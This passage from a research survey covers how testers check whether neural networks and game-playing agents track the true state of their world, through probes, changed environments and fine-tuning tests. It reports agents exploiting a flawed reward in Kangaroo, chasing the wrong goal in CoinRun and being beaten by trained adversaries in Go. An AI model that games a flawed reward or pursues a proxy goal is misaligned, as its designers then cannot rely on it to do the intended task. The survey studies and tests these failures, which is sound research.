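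Vafa and colleagues used an algorithm to reconstruct the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. The algorithm keeps the real intersections, uses real streets as long as a route is valid, and invents a street where the route would otherwise break off. The resulting map has streets labelled "north-west" that run east, and streets that would need flyovers above other streets. They also took routes from the true map and inserted random errors at the model's error rate. These routes gave a map much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors are not just random. But the algorithm turns any set of routes into a map, so the strange map is not evidence that the network contains one like it.

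The contrast was even clearer in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A model trained on championship games and one trained on synthetic games both did well on the one-step test. The championship-trained model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on recall, while the synthetic-trained model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the experimenters replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the championship-trained model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, and the synthetic-trained model completed 97%.

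The same work tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on a seating puzzle with three people and three chairs. The state is the set of seating plans that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on recall. The highest compression score in the results table is 0.53, for the larger Qwen 1.5 model, although according to the text every model scored below 40%. The scoring is strict, because a model failed a pair of histories if it judged even one of five test statements differently after them. If the five judgements were independent, GPT-4's 0.21 would mean that it judged about 73% of individual statements consistently.

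How incoherent the random-walk taxi model looks also depends a good deal on the threshold the tester picks. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, compression rose from about 0.5 to 0.79 while recall stayed at 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11. No setting gave the model perfect scores on both measures.

### Which distinctions carry over to a new task

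Language models and similar networks often serve as a starting point for other tasks. Engineers fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on a small set of new examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used fine-tuning as a test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps in scant data in one way and not another. Despite its name, the test does not read activations. For the car park, it would go like this:

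1. Postulate a state for every history, here the number of cars inside.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all histories with the same number of cars share a label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled histories.
4. Record which labels the copy gives to other histories.
5. Repeat with fresh labels, 100 times in all.

If the model generalises by the number of cars, it will give any two one-car histories the same label in every round, but a one-car history and a two-car history will share a label only by chance, in about half the rounds. If the model merges one car with two, one-car and two-car histories will share a label far more often.

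In the first application, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. In Newton's mechanics, what happens next depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, so these made up the postulated state. They then fine-tuned the model on numerical labels computed from that state. The fine-tuned model gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states.

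They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out the distance. When a simple predictor received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time. In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro saw ten force values from each of five solar systems and had to fill in the rest. Most of their answers were also poor, but they weren't told that the numbers were forces.

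The experimenters got nearly the same results when they switched to pairs of bodies with similar masses. This counts against the possible objection that no model could learn the planet's mass, a part of the postulated state, from the original training data. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so those data contain almost no information about it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the data instead. The original experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially gave each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs to make the transformers more stable. When a transformer saw only the last two positions, a probe could read the gravitational force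 from its activations almost perfectly. When it saw the last 100, the probe read the force less accurately but could read the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The transformer's predictions were also more accurate with 100 positions than with two.

A network can predict orbits well using Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces. A test that assumes Newton's state may give such a network a low score, even though it has kept all the information it needs for prediction. Liu and colleagues relied on probing activations and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unknown whether their two-position transformer would pass.

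Vafa and colleagues used Othello to test more precisely which states a model merges. They trained five types of network to predict the next move, and each one's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. On the fine-tuning test, a score of 1 for separating different boards would mean the network generalises by the full board. The five networks scored between 0.61 and 0.80. A transformer that had never seen Othello before fine-tuning scored 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the trained transformer, so learning to predict moves had made the transformer treat different boards more alike.

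They suspected that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, much as someone might group car parks into empty, partly full and full. To check, they split the pairs of different boards into those that allow the same next moves and those that don't:

| Network | Separation, same legal moves | Separation, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
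| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks treat boards with the same legal moves as more alike than boards with different legal moves. They merge such boards only partially, since a network that always gave them the same label would score 0, and none of the five did. In a further experiment, networks were fine-tuned to output the board itself. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

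The networks may not have lost the rest of the board. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually allow different ones later, so a network that couldn't tell them apart should soon make mistakes. A transformer rereads the whole game before each move, so it could work out the legal moves afresh every time. The other four types read each move once and have to carry what they need in memory, so they probably still encode much of the difference but don't rely on it when they learn something new. This isn't certain because, as the car park example shows, a model can sometimes favour legal moves without knowing the state.

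Either way, the merge tends to go with worse performance on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. Networks that did better on the inductive bias test tended to answer more accurately, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.96 depending on the question.

### Losing track of a state

An agent may also make a distinction at first and lose it later. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied this in language-model agents with three kinds of simulated task: moving objects between rooms and containers, getting through a building with locked doors, and running software tools that need the outputs of earlier tools. At each step, the model used a structured summary of the world to choose an action, then updated the summary with the result in a separate call. The simulator kept the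 true state, so the experimenters could compare the summary with it at every step.

The experiments mainly varied state size and dependency. State size is the number of facts the agent has to track, and was set to 5, 10, 20 or 40. Dependency is the number of conditions that link an action to the current state, and ranged from 1 to 6. The main experiment had 100 runs for each combination, with up to 40 steps per run.

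On the object task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20 or above. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, its success dropped at a size of about 14, compared with about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4o's success dropped at a smaller size than GPT-4o mini's, although Song and Cai write that stronger models drop at larger sizes. Success also fell steeply on the other two tasks, though dependency mattered about as much as size with locked doors, and the drop came sooner with software tools.

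They compare the drop to water coming to the boil, and argue that accumulated small errors would cause a more gradual decline. That is doubtful for long tasks, where a modest loss of reliability at each step can cause a sharp drop in success. If a single mistake ruins a 40-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 67% of runs. At 95% per step it succeeds in 13%, and at 90% in under 2%.

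The order of events is more informative than the steepness. Song and Cai count the true state as lost when the summary's agreement with it, averaged over a few steps, falls below half. They looked at failed runs near the drop in which both this loss and an invalid action occurred. Depending on the task and the model, the agent lost the state before its first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs, and at the same step in nearly all the others. The median lead was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the object task, average agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action and 39% at the step of that action. Since this agent chooses its actions from the summary, errors in the summary directly affect its actions. The loss and the first invalid action might occur in a different order in an agent that rereads its full history at every step.

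This fault differs from the lights-only car's. At size 5, the agent tracked the same kinds of facts well enough to succeed every time, so it can make the distinctions but loses them on larger tasks. The lights-only car goes wrong at the first green light with an officer, however short the trip. Checking the summary against the real world every few steps might help the agent, but it wouldn't help the car, because the car has no separate group for officers.

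A tester can find out which fault an agent has by keeping the present observation the same and varying what came before it. Suppose an officer walks into the junction and a lorry then hides her. The car now sees a green light and a lorry, just as it would if no officer had come. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, defines a behavioural distance that adds up, over all actions, how much each action's probability differs between the two pasts. If the car stops with probability 0.9 after seeing the officer and 0.1 otherwise, the distance is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. If the car loses track of the officer, the distance would start large and shrink the longer the lorry stays. It would be zero from the start if the car never made the distinction or never acts on it.

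Galozy extends the idea to comparing two policies. They are behaviourally equivalent, up to a margin ε, if their action probabilities at the chosen observation differ by at most ε in total after every past in the tester's set. The result depends on that set, so two cars that are equivalent on one set may no longer be equivalent if the tester adds a past that includes an officer.

A small distance limits how well an agent can do. Suppose two hidden situations need different actions, and the wrong action costs at least Δ. If the behavioural distance is at most ε, then for some mix of the two situations the agent falls short of the best possible return by at least

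Δ(1 − ε) / 2.

In Galozy's grid world, a policy with a distance of zero ignored a clue about where the reward was and always went to the same place. It scored well when the reward was there 90% of the time and badly when the odds were reversed. A policy with a distance of 2 did about equally well in both conditions.

### Wrong output without a merged state

Low distinction scores can have causes other than a merge. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) points out that a chess model trained to predict the next move in good games cannot separate illegal moves from bad ones, because it sees neither. The taxi model trained on shortest routes has the same problem. It may give a legal turn away from the destination a probability below 1% because no training route would include it. That lowers its recall even if the model represents the taxi's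 location exactly.

Balogh and Jelasity also object that the probability threshold is arbitrary, and they avoid using one by having an opponent play against the model. The opponent makes only legal moves and picks the one after which the model is most likely to reply illegally. A single illegal reply proves that the model does not always follow the rules, so there is no need to define which sequences it accepts. They trained 24 chess models, and the opponent forced illegal moves from all of them. The models with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. The opponent forced an illegal move from one of these, trained on 16 million human games, in about 39% of games that started from familiar openings and 86% of those that started with 60 random legal moves.

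Even an illegal move needn't come from a merged state. In another version of the attack, Balogh and Jelasity used a probe to read the board from the model's activations and had the opponent steer towards positions where the probe was most wrong. For the models with the most training data, at most about a fifth of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe recovered. In the other cases, the activations held enough information to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. This suggests that the model encodes the distinction but does not use it. A test of outputs alone would have recorded these moves as failures to track the board.

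Somebody has to supply the states, rules or histories that these tests use, as with the theorem about agents that pursue many goals. The compression and distinction metrics require the rules of a finite automaton. The chess method can handle more complicated rules, but the tester still needs to know which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning test can only check a state that the tester has postulated. Behavioural distance requires only two histories that should lead to different actions, but the tester still has to think of them. Changing the environment and watching what the agent does, as researchers have done with altered Atari games, requires no list of states, only an idea of what to change.

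## Tests in changed environments

Tests in changed environments separate two features that always occurred together in training, where the agent earned the same reward whichever one it followed. The tester then observes which one the agent follows. For example, to expose a car that stops for high-visibility jackets rather than for officers, a tester has to put a jacket on someone who is not an officer.

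Pong, an early video game, is a well-studied case. Two players slide paddles up and down to return a ball. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. In the version researchers usually train agents on, the computer controls the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down. An agent can therefore tell how high the ball is from either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

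| Ball | Opponent's paddle | In ordinary play | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | common | moves up | moves up |
| low | low | common | moves down | moves down |
| high | low | rare | moves up | moves down |
| low | high | rare | moves down | moves up |

The agent that follows the paddle treats "ball high, paddle high" and "ball low, paddle high" as the same state and moves up in both. This aliasing barely affects its performance while the situations in the last two rows are rare.

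### Hiding and freezing the opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They let a random player play 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels of the field, a guess based on the opponent's paddle is typically off by about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so such a guess is accurate enough to return most balls.

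Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent receives a list of objects with their positions, computes relations such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest it did so because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue.

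They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The readable agents and ordinary deep networks both dropped to the level of random play. Readable agents trained without the opponent on their list could play both versions. They scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that had the opponent on their list, so the agents never needed the opponent's paddle to play well.

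The readable agent clearly lost the distinction in its decision tree, which didn't use the ball's position even though the input included it. The result for the deep networks is harder to interpret because they had never played with only one paddle on the screen. The unfamiliar picture might have disrupted their play even if they normally used the ball's position.

A smaller change avoids this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) froze the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Both paddles and the ball stay visible, but the opponent's position no longer indicates where the ball is. Scores fell from 19 to −15 for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, and from 18 to −15 for PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. An agent loses a point only when it misses the ball,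 so these agents had become bad at returning it.

Reliance on the opponent isn't inevitable, though. IMPALA, which trains on experience from many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6. Two PPO agents that saw the objects without the background dropped from 18 and 19 to 12.

Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already suspected the problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, though Delfosse and colleagues call it previously unknown. They wrote their own Pong and trained agents against an opponent that always tracked the ball. After about 6,000 rounds of training, these agents often reached 21 points. The agents did no better than random play against a person, or against an opponent that moved at random whenever the ball was going away from it. An agent that trained against this less predictable opponent from the start never got past 15 points in 10,000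 rounds.

Neuwirth and Riley guessed that a more visible ball could replace the cue from the opponent's paddle, so they made the ball 6 pixels wide instead of 2. The resulting agent outperformed all their other agents and could compete with a person. This suggests that agents rely on the opponent partly because the ball is hard to see.

An agent may also do badly against a new opponent because it has learned to exploit the old one. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that DQN agents perfect a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent cannot return, and that changing the opponent during training makes them play more robustly. If the shot no longer works, the agent would score fewer points, but this doesn't readily explain why it stops returning the ball.

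### Why heat maps missed it

Researchers had already been studying what Pong agents respond to for years, usually with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made these maps by blurring small patches across the screen one at a time, running the network again after each and measuring how much its scores for the possible actions changed.

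The method can expose a shortcut. Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert player's move, and trained agents to copy the expert. They trained control agents with random values in those pixels. Nobody could distinguish the two kinds of agent by watching them play, but the heat maps highlighted the added pixels only for the agents that used them. Among 31 students who watched videos of one agent of each kind, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust before seeing the heat maps, and 58.1% did afterward.

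The maps for Pong were harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues' agent responded to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that it had overfitted to a predictable opponent by learning habits that worked only against that opponent. They did not identify the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. Delfosse and colleagues' maps of their own deep networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks appeared to be playing sensibly.

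A heat map shows where a network is sensitive, but not what it uses the information for. A bright spot on the opponent's paddle isn't suspicious, because a good player also watches that paddle to aim past it. A bright spot on the ball might mean that the agent uses the ball's distance to time its moves but infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The maps also came from ordinary games, in which the ball and the paddle almost always indicate the same height. Blurring one of them makes that cue less certain, but never creates an image in which the two conflict.

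*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed the use of saliency maps and found 11 papers that relied on them for a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of these claims had further experimental evidence, and for one of the three, that evidence was just more saliency maps.

They also ran tests of their own, including one on Amidar, a maze game in which the agent's heat map often highlighted the displayed score, which has no bearing on the best move. They changed the displayed number in four ways. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, and random numbers and repeated resets to zero clearly hurt it, but the heat maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. This agent's fault is the reverse of the one in Pong, because it responds to a difference that it should ignore. The heat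 map correctly highlighted the score but didn't show how much performance would fall when the score was changed.

### Making games easier

An agent may do worse in a changed game only because the game has become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person. Their software, HackAtari, alters games for the Atari 2600, a console whose games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, it freezes the opponent whenever the ball is heading for the agent. It reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to tell which way the ball is moving, and holds the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value.

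HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The main test used 17 games and 32 variations, as listed in the appendix, though the main text once gives 30 variations. The deep-learning algorithms were DQN, three refinements of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Every agent had trained only on the original games and played 30 episodes of each version without further learning.

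For comparison, 160 people took part in an online study, and 128 remained after exclusions. (The main text also gives a figure of 134.) Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. These are some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
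| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They got slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man. Every algorithm did worse on average across the variations. IMPALA held up best among the deep-learning algorithms and still scored above expert human players on average, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

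In that count, performance means the margin over random play. Bowling is one of the ten games, even though IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62. The variation raised the random player's score more, from 63 to 90, so IMPALA fell further behind it.

Delfosse and colleagues' readable agents had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. Blüml and colleagues infer that architecture matters more than the learning algorithm. In their main text, they describe IMPALA as the only deep-learning agent with a more complex network, but according to their appendix, PPO also used an IMPALA-style network, so it isn't clear what made IMPALA more robust.

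The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks in the table. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may be practice. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Most people were beginners with low scores, so they had more room to improve and fewer points to lose. But practice doesn't explain the gap in Freeway, where beginners doubled their score when the cars stopped and DQN no longer got a single chicken across the road. These results don't show that all AI agents fail in this way, because each network had trained on only one game.

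The drops also have different causes. In Boxing and Breakout, the agents respond differently to a white boxer and a red one, or to a paddle in its old and new colours, though the designers would like them to ignore these distinctions. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. With the monkeys gone, you would expect an agent that learned to maximise its reward to score zero. That drop comes from a flawed reward, and the agent needn't have confused any states. Of the games in the table, Pong is the clearest example of a merge.

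In Freeway, when all the cars stand still, PPO drops from 31 to 8 and IMPALA rises slightly, from 33 to 35. When the cars stop at the edge instead, PPO rises to 39 and IMPALA drops to 11. Running only one of these tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the two agents.

### The coin at the end of the level

An older example is CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) to test whether agents cope with new levels. The character starts on the far left, the coin is on the far right, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" are therefore equally good policies in training, however many levels the agent sees.

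In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. Their agent still dodged the obstacles competently, so the new levels had not simply confused it.

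Counting coins would have hidden the problem, because an agent that runs to the right collects many coins that happen to lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that a fairly simple remedy, varying the coin's position in training, made the agent more likely to pursue the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* describes a different method, in which the agent keeps learning in the changed levels without seeing its reward. That agent turns back for a missed coin in a situation where the standard agent stays stuck.

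Langosco and colleagues call this a wrong goal, which is probably the better description. The agent may recognise the coin but not pursue it, or it may not distinguish the coin from the background. Its behaviour would be the same in either case. The test does show that the coin's position has little influence on where the agent goes. In training, collecting the coin ended the level, so the agent was never at the far wall with the coin behind it. Like the car that never meets an officer in training, it lost nothing by ignoring the coin's position.

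### Encircled groups in Go

In Pong and CoinRun, the testers had to think of the change themselves. Testers can instead train a second agent to find situations that the first one handles badly, much as the chess opponent in the previous section searched for positions that provoke illegal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, where they targeted KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

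In Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacking agent learned to let KataGo surround one of its groups, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring. The attacker then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poor Go by ordinary standards. The attack also worked against other Go programs, and a strong human player learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

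KataGo's goal was to win, so a wrong goal is not a plausible explanation. A failure of search is more plausible. KataGo combines a network that evaluates positions with a search that looks ahead along promising lines of play, and the search might have missed the capture. More search made the attack less successful but didn't stop it, and the network without any search lost almost every game. The search depends on the network to decide which lines are promising, so if the network evaluates a doomed ring as safe, the search will tend to explore other lines.

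The fault therefore seems to start in the network's evaluation. The network may represent endangered and safe rings as the same state, which would explain the fault. But this is an inference from KataGo's moves, and the network's activations might still differ between the two kinds of ring.

Later attempts at defence make it less likely that a gap in the training data is the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that a version of KataGo trained partly on positions from the attack was still vulnerable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new forms of encirclement. A modest amount of variety taught the CoinRun agent the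 missing distinction, whereas many examples taught the Go programs to recognise particular attacks but not the general rule.

### When fewer states help

Discarding some distinctions can also help an agent cope with a changed environment. Some of the agents in the HackAtari study received binary masks, which show where objects are but not what colour they are, so these agents could not respond to a change in colour. In Boxing, the PPO agent with binary masks scored 96 both before and after its boxer turned red, while ordinary PPO dropped from 99 to −1. In River Raid, a change of colours reduced ordinary PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, but the score with binary masks only fell from 7,958 to 7,850. Removing colour helps only where colour is irrelevant. As Delfosse and colleagues point out, colour distinguishes harmless ghosts from dangerous ones in Ms. Pac-Man.

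*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for small partitions. Its example resembles the children's game of hot and cold. An agent searches an infinite grid for a goal. It never sees its position, and learns only whether its last step took it closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and much further away in the test.

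An agent that treated every sequence of moves and signals as a separate state would keep running into states it had never seen. Mustakim and Lehnert put a limit on the damage, even for an agent that starts from the same places as in training. If it acts perfectly in every history it has already met, its expected total reward falls short of the optimum by at most

d × V / (1 − γ),

where d is the share of its time spent in new histories, with later steps counting for less, and V is the largest possible total reward. At γ = 0.9, this is 10 × d × V. Once the agent spends a tenth of its time in new histories, the bound equals the whole possible reward and guarantees nothing.

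The agent can instead sort those histories into eight groups that correspond to directions of movement. Knowing the current group is enough to reach the goal in nearly the shortest time from any distance. The agent can learn what to do in each group while it is close to the goal, then use the same rules a thousand steps away.

Mustakim and Lehnert's main theorem splits the loss in the test into two parts. Approximation error comes from merging states that differ in ways that matter, and estimation error comes from having learned too little about each group. With fewer groups, the agent gets more experience of each, which reduces the estimation error. A small partition therefore helps only as long as the approximation error stays low. The paper leaves the question of how a network could learn such a partition to further research.

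This is compatible with the Pong results. The eight groups merge positions that call for the same move, but an agent that follows the opponent's paddle merges ones that call for opposite moves. Having few states needn't hurt at Pong either, since one successful policy needed only three.

### What a drop in score can show

A drop in score shows that the agent depended on something the tester changed, but it doesn't show which thing, because most changes alter several at once. Atrey and colleagues call a change "fat-hand" if it is meant to alter one thing but also alters others that matter. Removing the Pong opponent from the screen is arguably an example, since it takes away the cue and also produces a picture unlike any in training.

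Some agents perform worse after almost any change to their environment. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders sideways by a single pixel, which most people wouldn't notice, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. Scores in this game vary a lot, but the drop is still large. PPO's score rose slightly, from 1,406 to 1,533. If DQN then does badly in another variation of the game, unfamiliarity may well be the cause. A tester should therefore include a control change that is about as visible as the change being tested but leaves the two linked features together. In Pong, this could be a slightly different shade for the opponent's paddle. If the agent still plays well with the new shade but fails when the paddle freezes, the unfamiliar look of the screen probably isn't the reason.

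It also helps if the test uses only familiar parts in a new combination, as the test with the frozen opponent does, unlike the one with the invisible opponent. The forced detours in the taxi experiment also did this, because every street and turn was normal.

The most informative control is to predict the mistake in advance. A confused agent could do anything, but one that follows the wrong feature should make a particular error. In CoinRun, that error is running past the coin to the end of the level, which the agent did. In Pong, an agent that reads the ball's height from the other paddle should move to the height where the opponent has frozen. The published scores don't show whether the deep networks did this, but a tester could find out by recording the paddle's position at every step.

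Finally, researchers also need to show that the changed task is still possible and that the original agent lacked only the right training. Human players can show the first, as in the HackAtari study, and retraining can show both. The readable agents trained without seeing the Pong opponent could play with or without it, and the CoinRun agents trained with the coin in varied places went to the coin. In both cases, the agents could learn to use the right feature once the other feature was no longer a reliable substitute.

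With all these controls, a tester can tell which feature guides the agent's behaviour and which does not. But an agent that runs past the coin may still encode exactly where the coin is, and the tester would have to examine its activations to find out.

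## Reading states from a network's activations

To find out whether an agent that runs past a coin still encodes the coin's position, researchers can train a probe on its activations.

### How to train and score a probe

Suppose a driverless car's designers want to know whether its network encodes an officer's raised arm. They would:

1. Run the network on many junction images for which they know whether an officer has an arm up.
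2. Record the activations at a chosen layer for each image.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on images from other drives.

The probe has to be tested on drives it wasn't trained on, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and it could otherwise score well by recognising the scene. With a language model, the tester also has to choose which token's activations to read, because the model computes separate activations for every token.

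High accuracy can mean very little. If an officer is signalling in 1% of the images, a probe that always answers "no officer" is right 99% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this with a measure called recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe that is right 99.5% of the time then has a recovery of 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement.

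A probe may also succeed partly by computing the state itself instead of reading it from the activations. A large probe could calculate the position in a board game from a list of moves, even if the network had only stored the list. Researchers therefore keep probes small, and many use linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations. For comparison, they can also train the same probe on an untrained network, whose activations still contain a scrambled version of the input. In a control task, they train the probe on random labels to see how well it can do by memorising. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error relative to that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

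With language models, it also helps to check how well the wording of the prompt alone predicts the state. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) probed Qwen3-8B, a small language model, while it acted as an agent that had to track which files were locked. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using only weighted word counts from the prompt reached 0.77, so the probes' score is little evidence that the model had worked out which files were locked.

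### Testing whether the network uses a fact

A probe that passes all these checks shows that a fact is decodable. The network may still not use that fact, which researchers can test with an intervention called activation patching. For the raised arm, the designers would take two images that differ only in whether the arm is raised. They would run the network on the arm-down image, replace its activations at one layer with those from the arm-up image, and let it finish. If the car now brakes, something in those activations affects braking.

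Mouseli and Moayedi measure the effect as the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

R = (patched output − arm-down output) / (arm-up output − arm-down output).

If the car brakes with probability 0.1 when the arm is down, 0.9 when it is up and 0.7 after the patch, then R = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

A more targeted edit adds only the direction in the activations that a probe associates with "arm up". Almost any large edit can disturb a network, so the experimenter should compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the network may hold a second copy of the fact elsewhere, or the edit may have changed the activations in a way that doesn't affect the later layers.

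### What the Othello board showed

Much of the interest in probing for states goes back to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue sequences of Othello moves. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, it predicted legal moves almost perfectly after training on 20 million games, although it was never given a description of the board. *Large language models learn to represent the world* reports that the original linear probes got about 25% of squares wrong, barely better than probes on an untrained network. Two-layer probes reduced the error to about 5% for a network trained on synthetic games and 12% for one trained on championship games, but they did not help with the untrained network.

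In 2023, Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes could then read the board with over 99% accuracy, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). When researchers edited the encoded board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, so the network uses this encoding.

A network could encode nearly the whole Othello board without having built a general model of its world, because predicting legal moves requires nearly the whole board. Li and colleagues point out that most of the board can be worked out from the list of legal moves, so the full board is close to the coarsest state that suffices for predicting them. The match isn't perfect, since Vafa and colleagues found pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. To find out whether a model keeps more than its task requires, a tester needs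 a task that can be done with a state clearly coarser than the full one.

### Which facts a language model keeps

Li and colleagues designed such a task, called RePlace. A language model reads about a row of containers, the objects in them and the arrangement it should bring about. It then lists the actions to take, which can be moving left or right, grabbing an object, or putting one down. In one example, the agent is at Basket A, which holds a creature and a letter. It has to end up holding the letter and a key, and to move a beer from the first container on its right to the second. The key is one container to the left. The best next action is to grab the letter.

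To choose that action, an agent only needs to know which object to handle next and whether to handle it here or move left or right. These two facts make up the π* abstraction, which preserves the best action. The Q* abstraction also includes the containers still to visit, the agent's position, what it is holding and what is within reach. A model must track every object to preserve the dynamics. Only the full state includes the containers' names, because nothing depends on them.

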